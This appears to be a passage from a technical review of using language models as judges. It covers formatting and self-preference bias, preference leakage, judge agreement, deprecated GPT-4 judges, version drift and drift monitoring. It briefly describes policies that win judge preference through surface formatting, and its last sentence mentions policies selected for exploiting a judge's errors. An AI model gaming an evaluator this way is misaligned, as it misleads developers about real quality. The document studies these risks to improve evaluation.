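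An evaluator can strip the formatting from both answers before judging or, as *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* suggests, add terms for lists and bold text to the AlpacaEval regression. Asking the judge to grade specific qualities may also help. In one dataset where GPT-4 graded helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, its preference for formatting was much weaker.

Correcting the reward model is harder. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair that contained bold text or lists, they lost 57 per cent of the data, and the reward model became less accurate. They had more success with a reward model that learns to predict the labels using two scores together. Training pushes one score to have no correlation with the amount of formatting, so the other score captures the effect of formatting, and developers can discard that second score. This reduced the preference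 for bold text from 89.0 to 54.5 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy on RewardBench, but the method works only for features that someone has thought to measure.

### A judge's own answers

Self-preference bias is the part of a judge's preference for its own answers that their quality does not explain. A strong model should often prefer its own answers because they are often better. Zheng and colleagues found that on MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 per cent higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25 per cent higher. But both also rated some other models higher than people did, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. With so little data, the researchers could not tell whether the judges were biased towards their own answers. A controlled test is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style can change its quality.

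Comparing several judges gives another estimate. The next table uses figures from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* to show the length-controlled win rates that each judge gave four models against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
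| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large scored itself 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored it, but it also scored the other three models 6.9 points higher on average, so it favored itself by about 6 points. Claude 3 Opus scored itself 2.9 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did and the others 5.6 points lower, a difference of 8.5 points. These effects are too large to ignore when two models are close, but all three judges ranked the models in the same order, and Claude and Mistral both preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to their own.

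With human labels, an evaluator can look at the judge's mistakes instead of its overall preferences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, count mistakes in each direction:

error bias = share of the other model's wins that the judge gives to the favoured model − share of the favoured model's wins that the judge gives to the other

Suppose people prefer model A's answer on 100 pairs and model B's on another 100. If the judge wrongly picks A on 30 pairs and wrongly picks B on 12, its error bias toward A is 18 percentage points. A judge that preferred A only because its answers were better would have an error bias of about zero, however often A won.

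Li and colleagues applied this measure to GPT-4's verdicts on models trained on its output, such as Vicuna, and found an error bias of 17.8 points. Changing the instruction or paraphrasing the answers did not reduce it, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 15.6. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced it the most, to 7.3. The measure does not identify the cause, so a preference for long or heavily formatted answers could account for some of the bias.

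### When the labeller is also the judge

If GPT-4 both labels the preference pairs and judges the finished policy, the win rate partly measures how well training copied GPT-4's preferences. For example, if training on GPT-4's labels led a policy to turn every answer into a list without changing the content, a GPT-4 judge might prefer the new answers to the old ones about 76 per cent of the time, going by Zhang and colleagues' figures. The training run would look successful to a developer, although users would have gained only a change of format.

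Li and colleagues call this kind of contamination preference leakage. In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. For each set of answers, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Qwen 2.5 14B. They compared these "student" models in pairs on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, using the three original models as judges.

For each student, the leakage score compares the win rate from its own teacher with the average of the win rates from the two teachers:

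excess = (own teacher's win rate − average) / average

The leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60 per cent win rate over Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40 per cent. The average is 50, and 60 is 20 per cent above it, so the excess for GPT-4o's student is 20 per cent. The excess for Gemini's student is also 20 per cent, which makes the leakage score 20 per cent. If one student were better and both judges gave it the same win rate, the score would be zero.

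The score for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 23.6 per cent with the Mistral students and 27.9 per cent with the Qwen students. For the pair Llama and Gemini, the averages were 16.4 and 21.9 per cent, and for the pair GPT-4o and Llama they were −0.1 and 1.7 per cent. The score measures disagreement between judges, so it would miss any bias that GPT-4o and Llama share, and a value near zero does not prove that those two judges were fair.

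The amount of leakage depended on how the judge was connected to the training data. The next table gives the average scores for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral 7B.

| Connection between judge and student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
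| An older or newer series from the same developer judged | 2.8% |
| Judge labelled the preference pairs for DPO | 5.2% |
| Judge's answers served only as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

The DPO result is the closest to the procedure in which GPT-4 labels the pairs. The researchers first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written instructions and answers, then sampled two answers to each prompt and had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between them. When two policies are evenly matched, a score of 5.2 per cent means the two judges' win rates differ by about 5 points, which is too little to explain the largest gaps between training methods but enough to reverse a close result.

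Li and colleagues did not test a reward model or online training. Leakage could be larger in those settings, since Zhang and colleagues found that online methods picked up more of a reward model's formatting bias. If two policies both learn from GPT-4's labels, the bias does not necessarily cancel when they are compared, because the method that optimises harder may copy more of it. The main TL;DR comparison by Swamy and colleagues avoids the most direct form of this problem, because people labelled the pairs and GPT-4o only judged the summaries.

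Much of the leakage came from surface features. In a later test, a small model rewrote the students' answers to remove one kind of feature at a time. Removing the teacher's style lowered the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, removing its formatting lowered it to 9.8, and removing its wording to 11.2. But the judges did not seem to recognise their students. GPT-4o identified its student's answer in only 52 per cent of pairs, which is close to chance, while a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4 per cent of the time. Leakage was weakest on mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong.

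When the researchers mixed the judge's answers with answers from people or other models in the training data, the score rose steadily with the judge's share, so no amount of contamination was safe. The simplest protection is to keep answers from the judge and other models in its series out of the training data. A judge from another company helps only if its preferences differ, and developers rarely publish enough about their training data for an evaluator to know whether they do.

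### When judges agree with one another

Researchers who use one model as both labeller and judge often defend the choice by showing that other models reach the same verdicts. Hahm and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to rank answers for their preference data and to compute win rates. They found that its win-rate verdicts agreed strongly with those of a Gemini model (kappa 0.77) and Claude Sonnet 4 (kappa 0.71). When ranking four answers, GPT-4.1 agreed less well with Gemini 3 Pro, with a Kendall correlation of 0.48, which means that the two models put about 74 per cent of pairs in the same order.

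These figures partly reflect how easy the comparisons were. The starting model in that study wrote both good answers and unhelpful or harmful ones, so many pairs had an obvious winner. Agreement can be much lower when the options are closer. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o and a DeepSeek judge agreed on 59 per cent of 7,200 comparisons that allowed ties, with a kappa of 0.39. Rewording the judge's instructions had a similar effect to changing the judge. Under three wordings, one version of the tested method won 40, 48 and 66 per cent of the same 50 comparisons.

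Perfect agreement between judges would not show that they are right. Suppose two judges each match human preference on 70 per cent of pairs. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with each other on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent of pairs. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair but are still wrong on 30 per cent. A kappa of 0.77 corresponds to agreement on about 88 per cent of pairs when each side wins half the time and there are no ties. Two judges with unrelated mistakes would have to be right 94 per cent of the time to agree that often. Judges that share a bias towards long, well-formatted answers could agree that often with far lower accuracy.

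*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) had six models mark how well other models had chosen and ordered calls to software tools, a task that a program could also mark by comparison with a correct solution. The judges gave the same mark 79.1 per cent of the time when they saw the correct solution and 92.6 per cent of the time when they did not. The researchers attribute the increase to the prompt, which made full marks the default when there was no solution to check against. On hard tasks without the solution, combining all six judges was no more accurate than using the best one, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

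Answers with no useful content have also scored highly on automatic benchmarks of this kind, so someone should read a sample of the winning answers, no matter how many judges prefer them.

Hahm and colleagues also ran a check with people, which is better evidence than agreement between models. Twenty participants chose the best and worst of four answers to each prompt, for 1,000 prompts in total. The bias that the researchers had planted was mentioning AI. Only the best answer mentioned AI in 36 per cent of cases, and only the worst did in 1.3 per cent. GPT-4.1's rankings showed nearly the same pattern, at 41 and 0.1 per cent. The participants judged answers from before RLHF, only some of which mentioned AI. Their choices therefore support GPT-4.1's preference labels, but not the win rates it later gave to policies that mentioned AI in every answer.

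## Replacing a judge that has been withdrawn

A "GPT-4 win rate" can come from any of several judges. Rafailov and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, AlpacaEval 2 uses one from November 2023, and Swamy and colleagues used GPT-4o. OpenAI has withdrawn most of these versions and will soon withdraw the rest. Anyone comparing a new policy with published results therefore has to find another judge and work out how its verdicts differ from those of the original.

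### The closing dates

Evaluation programs call a model through its provider's API. The table lists the benchmark judges and baselines that Lushtaku and colleagues give, with shutdown dates from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later version of the same list. One of the benchmarks is m-Arena-Hard, a translation of Arena-Hard into 23 languages.

| Version | Use in evaluation | API access ends |
|---|---|---|
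| gpt-4-0314 | Judge in the DPO paper, baseline for the first Arena-Hard | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | Judge and baseline for AlpacaEval 2, judge for the first Arena-Hard | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | Version behind the name "gpt-4", which MT-Bench gives for its judge | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo | General-purpose judge | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Judge for the second m-Arena-Hard | 23 October 2026 |
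| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Judge for the first m-Arena-Hard | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | Default judge in the newer Arena-Hard's code | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI's notices give two shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview. In September 2025, OpenAI scheduled the shutdown for 26 March 2026, but a notice from April 2026 listed the model again, for 23 October. The March date is the right one for evaluators. OpenAI now lists the model among those it shut down that day, and a user in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* pointed out in April that it was already unavailable. A later table by the same user gives the October date only for fine-tuned versions.

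By November, OpenAI's list of upcoming closures no longer included the models due to close in October, which suggests that they closed on schedule. The same list gives 14 January 2027 as the closing date for the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI announced those closures three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a closure. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), but that did not affect the API.

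OpenAI recommended replacing gpt-4-1106-preview with GPT-5 or GPT-4.1, but it is withdrawing both of those too. The original GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 five weeks later, so an evaluator who switched to either in March would need another judge within ten months.

### What happens to published win rates

If researchers saved the old judge's verdicts, anyone can still use them to calculate new error bars, compare two policies prompt by prompt or apply a different length correction. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, for example, holds GPT-4's verdicts on 72 models for all 500 prompts. The baseline's saved answers also remain usable, because a new judge needs only the text.

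Nobody can put a new policy on the old scale once the judge has been withdrawn. A different judge can compare the policy with the same AlpacaEval baseline on the same prompts, but the result is a different measurement. Even rewording the same judge's prompt can change a win rate, as happened with the two judge prompts in the DPO paper. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a vendor's glossary page, reports that the official leaderboard has had no update since December 2024. The software gained a GPT-4.1 option in 2025, but results from that option are not comparable with the published ones.

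### Three ways a new judge can differ

Developers often assume that a newer judge will simply be harsher. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this with 14,882 judge calls, fixing their predictions and analysis before each stage. They describe a judge's score for an answer as:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of several qualities, w is the weight it gives to each, b is its overall severity, and g turns the total into a score. A new version of the judge can change any of these without changing the others.

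If only b changes, all the scores rise or fall together and the order of the answers stays the same. A change in w can reverse the order. Suppose one summary rates 8 for accuracy and 4 for coverage, and another rates 4 and 8. With equal weights, both score 6. If the new judge gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and coverage 0.3, they score 6.8 and 5.2. No formula can convert the old scores into the new ones, because the old scores were identical. If g becomes too flat, the judge gives nearly every answer the same score and loses resolution, the ability to tell answers apart.

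Zhang and Yang used 348 machine-learning research proposals that came with quality scores and confirmed flaws from human reviewers. They set aside 48 as fixed test examples, including 12 sound and 12 flawed ones. Older and newer versions of three open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) scored the proposals one at a time. The table shows changes in average score, in standard deviations.

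| Judge | Change on frozen examples | Change on other proposals | Top 30% replaced | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Part of the turnover in the top 30 per cent is noise, because running the same version twice also changes the selection. The new versions added 12 points to that turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

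The new Qwen differed from the old one mainly in severity. The new Gemma was stricter on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so a single correction for severity would not work. The new Gemma may still be the better judge, because it separated sound proposals from flawed ones much more clearly than the old version did.

The new Mistral gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and the number of defects it listed separated sound proposals from flawed ones. It failed when it turned its assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same version had no such problem with code reviews. An evaluator therefore has to test a judge with the prompt and task it will be used with.

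To test whether the gap between the old and new versions came from knowing different things about the proposals, the researchers gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts. This closed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations.

### Stricter reviewers

Changes in severity can be far larger than these. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had language models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 cut the share of papers rated 3 or 4 out of 4, the accepting side of the scale, by 52 percentage points on 183 papers. Replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Hydrogen cut it by 53 percentage points on 60 papers. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison.

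The newer version was not necessarily closer to human judgment. On a smaller set of papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 82 per cent and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 per cent, while 31 per cent of human reviews favoured acceptance. Telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30 per cent of submissions left a gap of 79 points between their acceptance rates.

The two Claude versions agreed more on which papers were stronger than on how many to accept. Their percentile rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, but their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. Two runs of the same version had correlations of 0.87 and 0.94, so changing the version altered the ranking as well as the severity. Part of the difference came from the critiques. When Guo removed the scores and had each version rate the other's critiques, the newer critiques alone lowered acceptance by 35 points for Claude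 and 51 for Gemini.

### Testing a replacement on frozen examples

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on frozen examples before using its scores. The evaluator asks three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the judge still tell answers apart? | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed examples differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold its scores |
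| Has the order changed? | The old and new rankings agree less than two runs of either version do | Rescore everything or keep the old judge |
| Has only the severity changed? | The versions disagree on more than 10 per cent of pass-or-fail decisions | Recalibrate |

Recalibration uses the frozen examples to match each old score to a new one without changing the order. The researchers tried the test on a change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The newer model was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the frozen examples but still separated sound proposals from flawed ones, and the test recommended recalibration. On the larger pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations, and the versions disagreed on 33 per cent of pass-or-fail decisions. Recalibration cut this to 19 per cent, so the recommendation was useful, although the test had underestimated the shift.

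The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the exact numbers are provisional. The three outcomes can also overlap. On the larger pool, even Qwen's rankings changed by more than rerun noise, so anyone using Qwen to pick the best proposals would have to rescore them.

These judges scored one proposal at a time, so the results only partly carry over to win rates. If a judge becomes stricter by the same amount on both answers in a pair, its choice stays the same. A change in weights still matters, and a loss of resolution produces more ties or near-random choices, which pull win rates towards 50 per cent. The frozen examples for win rates should be pairs of answers with human labels and stored verdicts from the old judge. The evaluator should compare the two judges' win rates separately for each policy, since an average could hide a change that favours one policy.

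### When the judge changes without notice

A judge can change even if the evaluator keeps the same model and prompt. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) had a Gemini model label whether answers endorsed a stereotype, then rescored 150 of them a day later. Of the 75 answers that Gemini had first labelled as endorsements, 24 lost the label, and none of the others gained it. The likely cause was that the program connecting to Gemini had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens before Ferrara's prompt. Ferrara then kept the program at one version and rescored samples from the affected comparisons on a single day.

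The problem is worse for a developer who scores a product's answers continuously, because a falling score could mean a worse product or a changed judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the judge rescore one of 200 fixed, human-rated examples for every five new answers. Changes to the product cannot affect those examples, so a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings means the judge has changed.

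The method keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each frozen example, it multiplies the total by:

1 + λ × (current gap − usual gap)

λ controls how quickly the total reacts, and the method rescales the gaps to between 0 and 1. This version of the formula detects a judge that has become more lenient, and a second version with the sign reversed detects one that has become harsher. Suppose the judge used to match the human ratings but now scores each example 0.2 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The rescaled gap rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and with λ = 1 the total grows by 10 per cent with each example. It passes 100 after 49 examples, or about 245 new answers.

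If the judge has not changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the total has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. With five qualities to score and two directions for each, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10 per cent, however long the monitoring runs. The usual practice is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every new result, and each test is another opportunity for a false alarm. In Li's experiments on HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant answers, this practice raised an alarm in 75 per cent of runs where nothing had changed, compared with 3 per cent for the new method.

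A second alarm monitors the product's own scores. If both alarms go off, the method attributes the change to the judge unless the alarm on the frozen examples goes off much later. Li tested the method by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. It detected the change in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR summaries. When a stricter prompt lowered the judge's scores, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and all 120 on TL;DR. The method needs enough frozen examples. With 50 of them and one rescoring per 20 new answers, it detected the change of model in only 7 per cent of runs.

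### Choosing a replacement

It is safest to change judges while both are available. Anyone still using GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 has until 14 January 2027 to collect verdicts from the old and new judges on the same answers. After that, they can still compare a new judge with the old one on stored answers from existing policies, but they can't find out how the old judge would have treated a new policy, for example one that formats its answers differently.

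To compare results with earlier methods, the evaluator should have the new judge assess the old policies' answers instead of copying their published win rates. This is inexpensive if the answers still exist. Judging five old policies on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts in both orders takes 8,050 verdicts, which would cost about $2 at the price Lushtaku and colleagues report for Gemma 4 31B. If the answers are gone, someone has to run the old policies again, so researchers should publish the answers as well as the scores.

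An evaluator can keep a copy of an open-weight judge, so it stays available even if the provider shuts down its service. Using two or three judges from different developers also allows a comparison to continue if one becomes unavailable. If the judges disagree on which policy is better, the evaluator should report each result separately and ask people to judge a sample. Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence, since they can share biases.

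### JudgeArena and the limits of fixed weights

JudgeArena, the software from Lushtaku and colleagues, runs AlpacaEval, both versions of Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and m-Arena-Hard with a judge of the evaluator's choice. The judge can run on the evaluator's own computer or through a hosting service. The program reuses stored answers where they exist, generates the others and saves every verdict. By default, it asks the judge to give each answer a score from 0 to 10 and converts the difference into a preference:

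P(B beats A) = sigmoid(0.3 × (score of B − score of A))

Scores of 8 for B and 6 for A give 0.65. In the original benchmarks, the judge gives a verdict instead of scores, so JudgeArena's results are not comparable with the published leaderboards, even on the same prompts. Judging each pair of answers in both orders is optional, and the developers used only one order in their trial of eight models.

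Each run also saves the full command, the settings, the software versions and hashes of the judge's prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It changes if anyone edits the text, so another researcher can check whether two runs used the same instructions. Each run saves the judge's name but no hash of its weights, so an evaluator should also record the judge's exact revision, as Zhang and Yang did.

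Saved weights do not guarantee identical results. Calculations on graphics processors can vary slightly from run to run, and a hosting service can change its software or how it runs the model. The developers' trial used a hosted copy of Gemma. The number of bits used to store each weight can also affect results. Ferrara compared compressed copies of Qwen and Gemma and found that how often they challenged a stereotype changed little down to about 4 bits per weight, but fell by 25 to 54 points at 2.8 bits and below. Although Ferrara measured the models' own answers rather than their performance as judges, the result is a reason to record the precision as well as the model's name.

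A fixed judge also keeps its biases and mistakes. Its agreement with people can fall as policies improve or start to write in new ways, so evaluators still need fresh human labels. An open-weight judge may also come from the same series as the policy, which risks preference leakage. If developers use the same judge and public prompts for years, the prompts can enter training data, and they may increasingly select policies that exploit the judge's errors.
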